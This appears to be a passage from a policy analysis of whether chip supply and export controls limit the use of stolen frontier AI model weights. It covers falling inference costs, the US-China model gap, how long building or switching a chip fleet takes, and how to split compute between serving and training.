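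Record-keeping has a similar weakness. A data centre could account for enough of its chips' working hours to show that the remainder was too small for a banned training run. Such a run needs so many hours that small errors in the records don't matter much. But 24 chips are about seven in every million of China's estimated stock, and no plausible system of accounts would be that exact. Hundreds of thousands of the chips in China were probably smuggled in, so inspectors might not know they exist.

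Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring the use of a model requires knowing about every copy in operation. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and watching it closely, but this doesn't help once someone has stolen them. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well, but a project with three servers may involve only a handful of people who could report it. Investigators might have a better chance of noticing what the model does, such as an attack that sets off alarms, though a team that uses the model for advice or to read stolen documents may leave no evidence.

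### States, criminals and terrorists

Inference compute hardly limits a state like China in using a stolen model for targeted hacking, intelligence analysis and technical advice. It already has thousands of times as many chips as these uses need, and engineers who can get an unfamiliar model to run. Export controls would have to remove almost all of those chips before they affected such work. Its targets' defences and the fear of retaliation are more likely to restrain it.

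Criminals and terrorists face different obstacles. A wealthy criminal group could afford 24 H200s, which at about $24,000 each come to under $600,000 before the servers and networking. Export controls apply mainly to particular countries, so a group elsewhere might be able to buy the servers openly. In Sytsma's framework, raising the cost of a capability deters only those for whom it is barely worth having. Some small groups may be in that position, but a large state is not.

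For criminal and terrorist groups, getting the weights is probably harder than getting the compute to run them. A group that could not break into a leading laboratory would have to wait for a leak or for a state willing to share. Most criminals also have little reason to try, since they can already find victims with cheap open models, and their income grows with the number of organisations they attack. A terrorist group seeking a single catastrophic success would gain more from the stolen model and would need very few copies. It would still have to obtain the weights and carry out any physical steps, and governments can obstruct both without controlling chips.

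## The falling cost of running a given capability

The number of chips a job needs keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance drops about 13-fold a year. If a thief benefited from the full drop, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 7,700 in a year. But much of the drop comes from newer models, newer chips and lower profit margins, which do little to help a thief who keeps running the same stolen model. That thief might need half as many chips after the first year, and further reductions would probably be slower.

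### How fast the price falls

Epoch AI's estimate, described in Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI found the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years. On average, that price fell by 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, it halves every 3.2 months and falls to about 8 per cent of its starting level in a year, which is the 13-fold drop. The measurements in the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), start in 2023, though coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

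In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

The price of a given capability fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors undercut it. A thief never pays that premium, so the steep early drop in price may help a thief least.

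Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's earlier study, *llm inference price trends*, found falls of between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found falls of only 5- to 10-fold for the best-value models between April 2024 and November 2025. It counted all the tokens a model used on a benchmark, not just the price per token, so a model with a low price per token did not count as cheap if it reasoned at length.

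The slowest estimated decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu built a price index for the whole market, adjusted for quality as statistical agencies do for computer prices. The index fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Two months in which important new models entered the data accounted for half of the total fall, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

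Zhu's index averages over every model on sale, whereas Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to get a result. Epoch AI's approach is more relevant here because someone with a job to do would pick the cheapest way. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap between their estimates, since even the cheapest models in the upper part of Zhu's capability range became only about 2.3 times cheaper a year. Zhu also measured prices per token, and newer models often need fewer tokens for the same job. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, too few to test Epoch AI's result.

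All these studies measure prices, which are an imperfect guide to the number of chips used. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline reflects AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. If subsidies have grown, computing requirements have fallen by less than prices.

### Where the savings come from

At least five things make a given capability cheaper. Chips improve, engineers write better software for serving models, operators store the weights at lower precision, developers train smaller models that match older, larger ones, and competition reduces profit margins.

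Gundlach and colleagues separated some of these. They removed the effect of margins by looking at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. They then divided by the improvement in chips, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30 per cent a year. Their figures for the best-value models give the following breakdown, in which the three factors in each column multiply to the total.

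| Cause | Science exam (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
| Competition and margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Everything else | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| **Total** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

Gundlach and colleagues call the third row algorithmic progress. It includes serving software and lower precision, as well as better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts, and nobody seems to have measured these separately. The figure of 3.2 has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and it depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the same method finds no clear fall in cost on the science exam after removing the effect of better chips.

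Some of the "everything else" comes from using more computation in training so that each use of the model takes less. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or distil a large one into it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the computation per use tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. At that rate, halving the computation per use takes two to four times as much.

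### What reaches a thief

The thief gains little from the changes in the first two rows of the table. Export controls block access to the best new chips, although Chinese chips are also improving. Cheaper chips let a buyer afford more of them, but a job still needs the same number of H100-equivalents. The thief pays no margin from the start, so it gains nothing when the owner's customers get a discount.

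Smaller new models probably account for the largest part of the third row, but a stolen model stays the same size. The thief could distil it into a smaller one, using the original as a teacher, but that takes a training run. The thief could also switch to a smaller model from a domestic developer, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.4, which is said to match models three or four times its size. The country would then get the full benefit of the falling cost, but it would have got that without stealing anything.

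The remaining sources of savings are software and precision. Better serving software helps a stolen model as much as any other, and perhaps more at first, because a thief without the owner's software may start with something very inefficient. Once the thief's engineers have caught up with the owner's, further gains should be slower. Designs that save memory, such as a compact cache, mostly have to be built into the model from the start.

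Lower precision is close to a one-off saving, because a thief who has gone from one byte per parameter to half a byte has little more to cut. If the developer has already prepared the model for half a byte, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, the thief can't make that saving.

Zhu found that the posted price of the same model falls by only about 7 per cent a year, and that newer, more capable models account for all of the quality-adjusted decline in price. The 7 per cent is better read as a low estimate of how much cheaper a frozen model becomes to run, because a seller who halves the cost of running a model can leave the price alone and keep the difference. Gundlach and colleagues noticed only one case in which a company changed the price of a proprietary model.

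The next table applies these rates to a job that needs 100,000 chips now, keeping the type of chip the same.

| What the thief gains in a year | Fall in cost | Chips needed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's whole estimate | 13-fold | 7,700 |
| All of Gundlach and colleagues' algorithmic progress | 3.2-fold | 31,000 |
| One halving of precision and nothing else | 2-fold | 50,000 |
| The fall in the posted price of an unchanged model | 1.07-fold | 93,000 |

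The second row is a rough ceiling for a frozen model because it includes savings that only a new model brings, though the first year's gain could exceed it if the model runs inefficiently at first. A gain of about twofold in the first year seems a reasonable guess, partly from better software and partly from lower numerical precision, with smaller gains in later years as the easy savings run out. A careful study of how much faster one unchanged model has become on one unchanged chip would be better evidence than any of these price series.

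### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help the rich as well as the poor. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a simple model. An actor invests *i* dollars in training. The price of hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations that buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, *f*ₐ, determines the performance *p* that those operations produce:

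*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance requires a smaller investment, so actors who could not afford it before can now reach it. This is called the access effect. The same improvements also raise the performance that a given investment produces. This is called the performance effect, and it benefits everyone, including those who were already ahead.

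The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But if everyone has the same access to the improvements, the biggest spenders still reach each new capability first and have moved on by the time others reach it. Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about running costs in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because frontier models also keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

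Pilz and colleagues wrote about training, and they assumed that each actor has only the capabilities of the models it trains itself. Theft breaks that assumption because the thief gets the leader's performance at once, without the investment, and has to pay only to run the model. The two effects apply fairly well to that cost too. Suppose the owner can run a million copies and the thief 100,000, and that running a copy becomes three times cheaper for both. The owner can then run three million copies and the thief 300,000, so the owner can still run ten times as many. But if the thief has useful work for only 250,000 copies, its supply of chips no longer limits it.

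In practice, the owner would gain more than the thief, because the owner can replace the model with a smaller or better one and run it on new chips, while the thief changes only the software and the numerical precision. Based on the estimates above, the owner's lead in the number of copies it can run at the same level of performance would grow.

In a shorter version of the same paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) identify two circumstances that affect who benefits. One is a performance ceiling, a level beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software already recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader gains little by improving on that, and everyone else can catch up as costs fall. The other is zero-sum competition, in which the reward comes from doing better than an opponent. In automated trading, a slight advantage in speed can be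 enough to take the profit, so a leader can keep winning with a small lead.

### How much time a control buys

The RAND framework by Sytsma, published in August 2026, also considers the role of governments. In this framework, an actor wants an AI capability once its value to them exceeds the cost of acquiring it. After a developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors want it. Governments will tolerate access by only some of them. Enforcement has to keep the capability from the rest, whose number grows over time.

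Falling costs can weaken controls even if nobody changes the rules. A threshold that only a few states could meet one year may exclude only small groups a few years later. Export controls and restrictions on cloud computing delay the spread of the capability by making compute more expensive to acquire.

The length of the delay can be worked out for a simple case. If a control multiplies the cost of a capability by *m*, and that cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the control postpones the date on which an actor can afford it by

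ln *m* ÷ ln *g* years.

| Annual fall in cost | Delay if a control doubles the cost | Delay if it raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 3 months | 11 months |
| 3.2-fold | 7 months | 2 years |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3.3 years |

These delays are illustrative and do not come from Sytsma's report. Doubling the cost delays someone who can use every new model and chip by about three months, but it might delay a thief whose model stays fixed by a year, because the thief's costs fall more slowly.

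In Sytsma's framework, controls fail only if three conditions hold at once. Policy can influence two of them, so Sytsma doesn't conclude that failure is inevitable. Governments can sustain controls for longer by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors to watch increases. A method that needs an inspector for every suspect gets more expensive with each new suspect, whereas a check that manufacturers build into every chip might not.

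The framework fits the spread of a capability to many buyers better than the theft of a model by one large state. A state that already has the weights and millions of chips has access to the model, and the chip limit affects only how much it can do with it.

### Does cheaper inference remove the chip limit?

Epoch AI's reply to Ord can be used against the chip argument. Although users have to pay for inference every time they run a model, the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly that the burden may not last. A chip shortage that makes a capability unaffordable this year may no longer matter for that capability in two years. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. If that continues, people without a data centre will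 soon be able to do jobs that require one today.

Defenders of the argument reply first that the gap in relative capacity persists. Export controls keep many of the newest chips away from China, and new chips are improving faster at running agents than at arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By the middle estimate, China's stock of chips grew only 1.8-fold in 2026. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

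Their second reply is that demand grows as prices fall. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, here written *ε*. If the cost per copy falls by a factor of *g* and the number of copies with useful work rises by *g*^*ε*, then the number of chips needed changes by a factor of

*g*^(*ε* − 1).

If the cost of running a given capability fell threefold and the elasticity of demand were 1.5, a state would need 1.7 times as many chips as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would need little more than half as many. A fall in cost reduces the number of chips needed only when elasticity is below 1, so the critics are right about those uses and the defenders are right about the rest.

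The elasticity looks high for AI as a whole. As Corvino noted, worldwide token use has been rising about fivefold a year. The average posted price per token in Zhu's data rose slightly, so unless discounts grew enormously, spending on tokens must have risen several times over. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and buyers still complain of shortages.

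Much of this demand, however, is for better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the best available score on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Users spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. A thief with a frozen model can buy longer reasoning but not a larger model, so demand for that model may grow more slowly than demand for AI in general.

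The critics' case is strongest for harms that require only a fixed level of ability. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into a simulated company network for $168. A threefold fall in cost would bring that to $56, and a 13-fold fall to about $13. Improvements in other models don't make the network harder to break into unless its owner uses those models to repair it. A few servers could already handle low-volume uses like this, and falling costs let more people afford them.

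Mass surveillance needs a great many copies of a model, so it is one of the uses that a chip shortage restricts most. But a model good enough to recognise a banned conversation or a wanted face does not have to keep improving, and the population to be watched hardly grows. Monitoring a million feeds with one copy each would take about 710,000 H200s at 1.4 agents per chip. A threefold reduction in the compute each copy needs would lower that to about 240,000, and a 13-fold reduction would lower it to about 55,000. China could get the larger reduction without stealing a new model each year, because its own developers would eventually make small models that can do the job. Chip controls might therefore delay this use by a year or two, but they would be a poor way to prevent it.

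Competition between states supports the argument that inference compute limits the use of stolen models, even as running costs fall. A country that runs agents to design weapons, find software flaws or speed up AI research is trying to get ahead of a rival doing the same. If both can run three times as many copies next year, neither has gained on the other. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could also use its larger supply of inference compute for defence, by running more copies of a model or running them faster, even after rivals have models that are nearly as good.

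The advantage of having more compute fails where attack is much easier than defence. However many copies of a very capable protein model a defender runs, they may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The advantage also shrinks in any part of the economy where performance reaches a ceiling. Once ordinary AI agents can handle a country's invoices and customer complaints, a rival with ten times as many chips gains nothing by using the extra chips for those tasks.

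## How quickly a stolen model ages compared with the time to build a fleet

A stolen model is most valuable on the day of the theft. The thief's own developers keep improving their models, and once they have one as good, running the stolen model adds nothing. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models two to nine months behind American ones. A large new fleet of chips can take longer than that to assemble, so a state that had to build one after the theft would miss much of the model's useful life. But China already has a fleet, and changing the model it runs may take only weeks or a few months.

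### The margin over the thief's own models

At any moment, the benefit of a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best model the state could otherwise run. Ratings from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) give an idea of this gap. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had then tested, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

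A stolen model's lead must be measured against the model the state would have had without the theft. If the state uses the stolen model to train a better domestic one, the gap between the two shrinks sooner, but part of the domestic model's improvement came from the theft. Some of what the state gains by using the stolen model, such as documents taken from a rival's network, also outlasts the model's lead.

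### Estimates from 2026

The table shows how far three Chinese models trailed the American frontier when they came out. The V4 Pro figures come from CAISI. Those for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and those for Kimi K3 from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

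| Model and release | Basis of the comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's tests in five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's tests, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's hacking tests | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June | UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June | UK AISI's long simulated attacks | almost 7 |
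| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI settled on its tests before seeing the results and included some unpublished ones, which developers cannot train for. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a mathematics contest for school students, which is too close to full marks to show which model is ahead. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

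scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis' index. Kimi K3 does worse on Epoch AI's index, which estimates the difficulty of each test from the results of many models. This is partly because K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in mathematics. K3 also fell well short of the newest American models at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

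Press reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" when the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent in October. These figures are a poor guide to how long a stolen model would stay ahead, because a 3 per cent lead could represent a month's progress on a new test or a year's on one where models already score near the maximum.

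Estimates in months can also measure either a backward-looking gap, which is the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, or a forward-looking gap, which is the time until Chinese models match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap is the relevant one for a thief, because it determines how long the stolen model stays ahead of Chinese models.

The forward-looking gap can be much longer when the leader has just made a large advance. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match the overall ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its announcement on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average and scored 8 points lower. It also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. If open-weight models improve at the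 same pace, they need about seven months to gain 8 points, which is longer than their four-month lag.

Chinese developers caught up at building exploits sooner than that projection implied. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that less than six months after the Mythos Preview announcement, an open-weight Chinese model could also build complete exploits without help. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

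Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. On a test of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

People also disagree about whether the gap is closing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says it has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, the lower end of the range, but he doesn't explain how he measured it. In June, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7. But in late November, Ahmed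 (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the American lead could widen to nine months.

The longer record suggests a gap of more than two or three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Nine months therefore seems a reasonable guess for how long a newly released American model would keep some lead in general ability. For hacking, five or six months may be closer.

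### Models that are not yet on sale

A thief who copies weights from a developer's servers can get a model before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Fable 5, a model of similar ability, went on general sale on 9 June. Someone who stole the weights in February would have had them 15 weeks before customers could use anything comparable.

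The estimated gap between US and Chinese models can change substantially when it is measured from first internal use instead of public release. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, the opening comment estimates the gap at under two months, based on the release dates of Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6. A reply estimates about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it.

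Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China could well have very good models in private. If so, a stolen model's lead over China's own models is smaller than public comparisons suggest, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

American developers could also unintentionally slow the ageing of a stolen model. Epoch AI notes that these developers could keep their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it harder for others to learn from the models' outputs. Chinese models would then take longer to catch up, and a successful theft would be worth more.

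### How long a fleet takes to build

The sale of Nvidia's H200 shows how slowly chips can arrive. The United States loosened its policy on H200 sales in January 2026, but reports of small deliveries came only in August. By then, a model stolen in January would have lost most of a nine-month margin.

China probably added about 1.55 million H100-equivalents during 2026, or 130,000 a month, including domestic production and smuggling. At that rate, building a new fleet half the size of its current stock would take 13 months. The fleet would need more chips if they all came from Huawei, since Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to the Hudson Institute.

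A company can build a data centre faster than that. In 2024 xAI and NVIDIA built the first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. NVIDIA said systems of this size usually take many months to years. xAI saved time by using an existing factory building, and it brought in gas turbines for power. Electricity should be less of an obstacle in China, which adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to Graylin. A new site still needs a grid connection.

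Getting a model to run can be quick if its developer has published everything needed. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. By 8 July CAISI had downloaded the weights, run the model on three types of Nvidia chip, tested it and written a 21-page report. Making a model run efficiently takes longer. The outside engineers who reproduced DeepSeek's system took about two months.

A stolen model might come without the software needed to run it, and replacing that software would take more work on Chinese chips. Graylin reports that the Chinese government has pushed some leading developers to tune their models for domestic chips before release, so those models are ready to run on them. Nobody will have done this for a stolen American model. Plausible guesses for how long a well-prepared team would need to get one running are a month on Nvidia chips and two or three months on Huawei's, but there is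 no public example to check them against.

AI may shorten this work. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level programs for GPUs, so a thief could have capable AI help before the stolen model was running.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that the stolen model's margin falls in a straight line to zero over *L* months, that the fleet stays the same size, and that use begins after *d* months. On a graph, the total possible benefit is a triangle with base *L*. What remains after the delay is a smaller triangle of the same shape, with base *L* − *d*. Since area grows with the square of the base, the thief keeps this share of the benefit:

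(1 − *d*/*L*)².

| Months until the margin is gone | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 69% | 25% | 0% |
| 9 | 79% | 44% | 11% |
| 12 | 84% | 56% | 25% |

If a stolen model starts with a nine-month lead, the first three months of delay remove more than half of the benefit, because the lead is largest at the start.

A thief building a fleet would start using the first chips before the last ones arrived. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing to full size over *T* months, and *T* is at least as long as the margin *L*, the thief gets *L*/(3*T*) of what a full fleet running from the first day would have produced. With a nine-month margin and 13 months of construction, that is 23 per cent.

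The straight line is an approximation. If domestic models cannot do a task at all until they reach a certain level, the stolen model's margin stays at full value until they reach it, then disappears. In that case the thief keeps 1 − *d*/*L* of the benefit, which is 67 per cent after a three-month delay and 33 per cent after six. Building exploits may be such a task, since GLM-5.2 failed every trial and its successor came close to Mythos Preview.

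A stolen model also becomes less useful for hacking as its targets repair their software. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 software flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once they fix a flaw, a thief with the same model can no longer exploit it.

These formulas count only the extra time needed to put a stolen model into service compared with a domestic one, for example because of missing software or the need for secrecy. Delays that affect every model equally do not count. Graylin says that security accreditation can take the American military more than 12 months, and cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with a model 20 months old. If a Chinese ministry took a year to approve any model, it would get both the stolen model and the domestic model that replaces it a year late, so the stolen model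 would still be the best one available to it for nine months.

### Switching an existing fleet

The main reply is that China does not need to build a fleet, because its companies already run large models on a stock equivalent to perhaps 3.5 million H100s. They replace those models every few months, and the recodechinaai article *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up—GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 Did, and They Came to Win* gives Chinese models a "shelf life of months at best". A state could load the stolen weights onto some of the same chips. The delay would then come mostly from engineering. With a nine-month margin, a one-month delay leaves 79 per cent of the benefit and a two-month delay leaves 60 per cent.

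The time it takes to build a fleet is mostly not an obstacle for a state that already has a large one. It is still an obstacle for a country with few chips, or for a company that stole a model and could run it only on its own chips.

Export controls limit the use of a stolen model mainly by keeping chips out in the years before the theft, so tightening them afterwards would do little. Suppose China used the same share of its old and new chips for the stolen model, and new ones kept arriving at 130,000 a month. Over a nine-month margin, the new chips would account for only about 10 per cent of the total benefit, because they would arrive gradually while the margin was shrinking.

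Switching to the stolen model improves a fleet's work without adding copies. If the chips are already busy, every copy of the stolen model displaces other work. Moonshot recently stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Switching makes sense only where the stolen model produces more value per chip than the model it replaces.

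That condition is harder to meet if the stolen model is larger. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, although Quilici and colleagues put it near Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. If the rumour is right, holding the weights would take at least 71 H200s at one byte per parameter. If the chips needed per copy rose in proportion to model size, a fleet running Kimi K3 could run only 28 per cent as many copies of Mythos, so each copy of Mythos would have to be worth at least 3.6 times as much as a copy of Kimi K3.

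A state would have little reason to move easy tasks to a stolen model, even if it were better than domestic ones. UK AISI compared Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, though prices are only a rough guide to the chips used. The state would do better to switch only the part of its fleet that works on problems domestic models often fail to solve.

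### Fleets built in advance and repeated theft

A state that expects to steal a model can buy chips early and use them for domestic models until the theft succeeds. It can also practise running a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A team that already ran Kimi K3 well on Huawei chips would have solved many of the problems that a stolen model would raise, though not those caused by an unfamiliar design.

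A state could also steal again. Suppose it obtains the newest American model every *s* months and needs *d* months to put each one into use, while the American lead stays the same. The model in use is then between *d* and *d* + *s* months old. As long as the oldest has not lost its margin entirely, the average margin, as a share of a new model's, is

1 − (*d* + *s*/2)/*L*.

If the state steals a model every six months, with a nine-month margin and a one-month delay, it keeps an average of 56 per cent of the full margin for as long as the thefts continue. Stealing one every three months raises the average to 72 per cent. After a single theft, the margin is gone in nine months. Repeated theft also makes building a new fleet more worthwhile, because chips that arrive too late for one stolen model can run the next.

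The developer would probably improve its security after discovering the first theft. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that copying its next model, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. The delay would help even if the thief eventually got the whole file, because the model would age during the copying. Three months of copying and one of engineering would leave the thief 31 per cent of the benefit from a nine-month margin. A thief who could compress the weights before sending them would lose less.

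## Dividing scarce chips between serving a stolen model and training new ones

A chip that is running a stolen model cannot also train a new one. A stolen model's lead lasts only months, so a state that used all its chips to run the model would soon lose that lead without having trained a successor. Theft frees some chips, since the state no longer has to train a model to match the one it stole. But final training runs account for only about 10 to 23 per cent of laboratories' spending on computing for research and development. Most of the rest goes to preparatory work such as experiments, which the state still needs to do if it wants to build the next model itself.

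### Where the last chip adds most

A state or company with a fixed stock of chips can use them to serve the stolen model (run it for users), run experiments, or train a successor. It gets the most value from its chips when an extra chip would add the same value in each use. If an extra chip would add more value in training than in serving, it gains by moving chips from serving to training until the two are equal.

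The best division depends on how far ahead the owner looks, because serving pays at once and training pays later. Suppose that a successor takes six months to develop. The state serves with a share *s* of its chips, which produces 100√*s* units of value a month, and uses the remaining share, *r*, to develop the successor. Once finished, the successor adds 50√*r* units a month for the *H* months left in the state's planning horizon. The square roots mean that each extra chip adds less than the one before. The state wants to make

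600√*s* + 50*H*√*r*

as large as possible, and does so when *r*/*s* = (*H*/12)². With an 18-month horizon, the state can use the successor for 12 months and should divide its chips evenly. Moving 1 per cent of the chips either way would then gain about 4.2 units and lose about as much.

A stolen model makes serving more valuable. If serving becomes worth half as much again and nothing else changes, the successor should get fewer chips:

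| Planning horizon | Share for the successor without theft | Share for the successor with the stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 10% |
| 18 months | 50% | 31% |
| 30 months | 80% | 64% |

These numbers are only illustrative. But a government in a military crisis could sensibly stop almost all training, while one preparing for a decade of competition should continue most of it, even if the stolen model is much better than its own.

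Real training is less smooth than the square root implies, because half a training run may produce nothing that anyone wants to use. A state with few chips may therefore have to choose between a full run and none. The type of chip also matters. Nvidia's H20 is good for generating text but slow at the arithmetic that training requires, so it is better used for serving even if the state is planning for the long term.

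The same chips can serve a model and train new ones at different times of day. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim wondered whether laboratories ran experiments at night, when fewer people use their chatbots. DeepSeek did, and its service left about 18 per cent of its servers' time free for other work.

### Training more to serve more cheaply

Developers can also use extra training to make serving cheaper, for example by training a small model for longer until it matches a larger one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out what this implies for a developer's budget. Suppose a developer can save α orders of magnitude of inference by spending β orders of magnitude more on training, with no change in quality. The cheapest plan then gives training a share of

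α ÷ (α + β)

of all computing, and gives inference the rest. If α and β are equal, the two should get the same amount. A developer spending 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could spend 10 on each and get the same results for 20 units instead of 101. If one order of magnitude of training saved two of inference, training should get two-thirds.

A stolen model reflects its owner's choice of how to divide compute between training and serving. Suppose the owner used 100 units of compute for training and will use 100 for serving, and the thief wants a tenth as much output. Running the stolen model would take the thief 10 units. If the thief instead trained an equally good model, it would choose a shorter training run and use more compute per unit of output, because it has fewer users. With α and β equal, the plan that uses the least compute takes about 32 units each for training and serving,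 or 63 in all. Theft saves 84 per cent of that. A thief that wanted as much output as the owner would save only half, 100 units out of 200.

A state with few chips can run only a few copies of a stolen model, which limits what it gets from the theft. But it is also the least able to train such a model itself, so stealing one saves it proportionally more compute.

The calculation leaves out experiments and assumes the thief knows how to train the model. Epoch AI adds that each known way of trading training compute for inference compute works only over a limited range, often about a factor of ten. It also notes that real developers cannot foresee demand.

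### How much computing theft frees

According to Epoch AI, press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) that year and projects $9 billion for 2025. On these figures, inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's computing in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI uses an inference share of 40 per cent, close to the roughly even split it later described.

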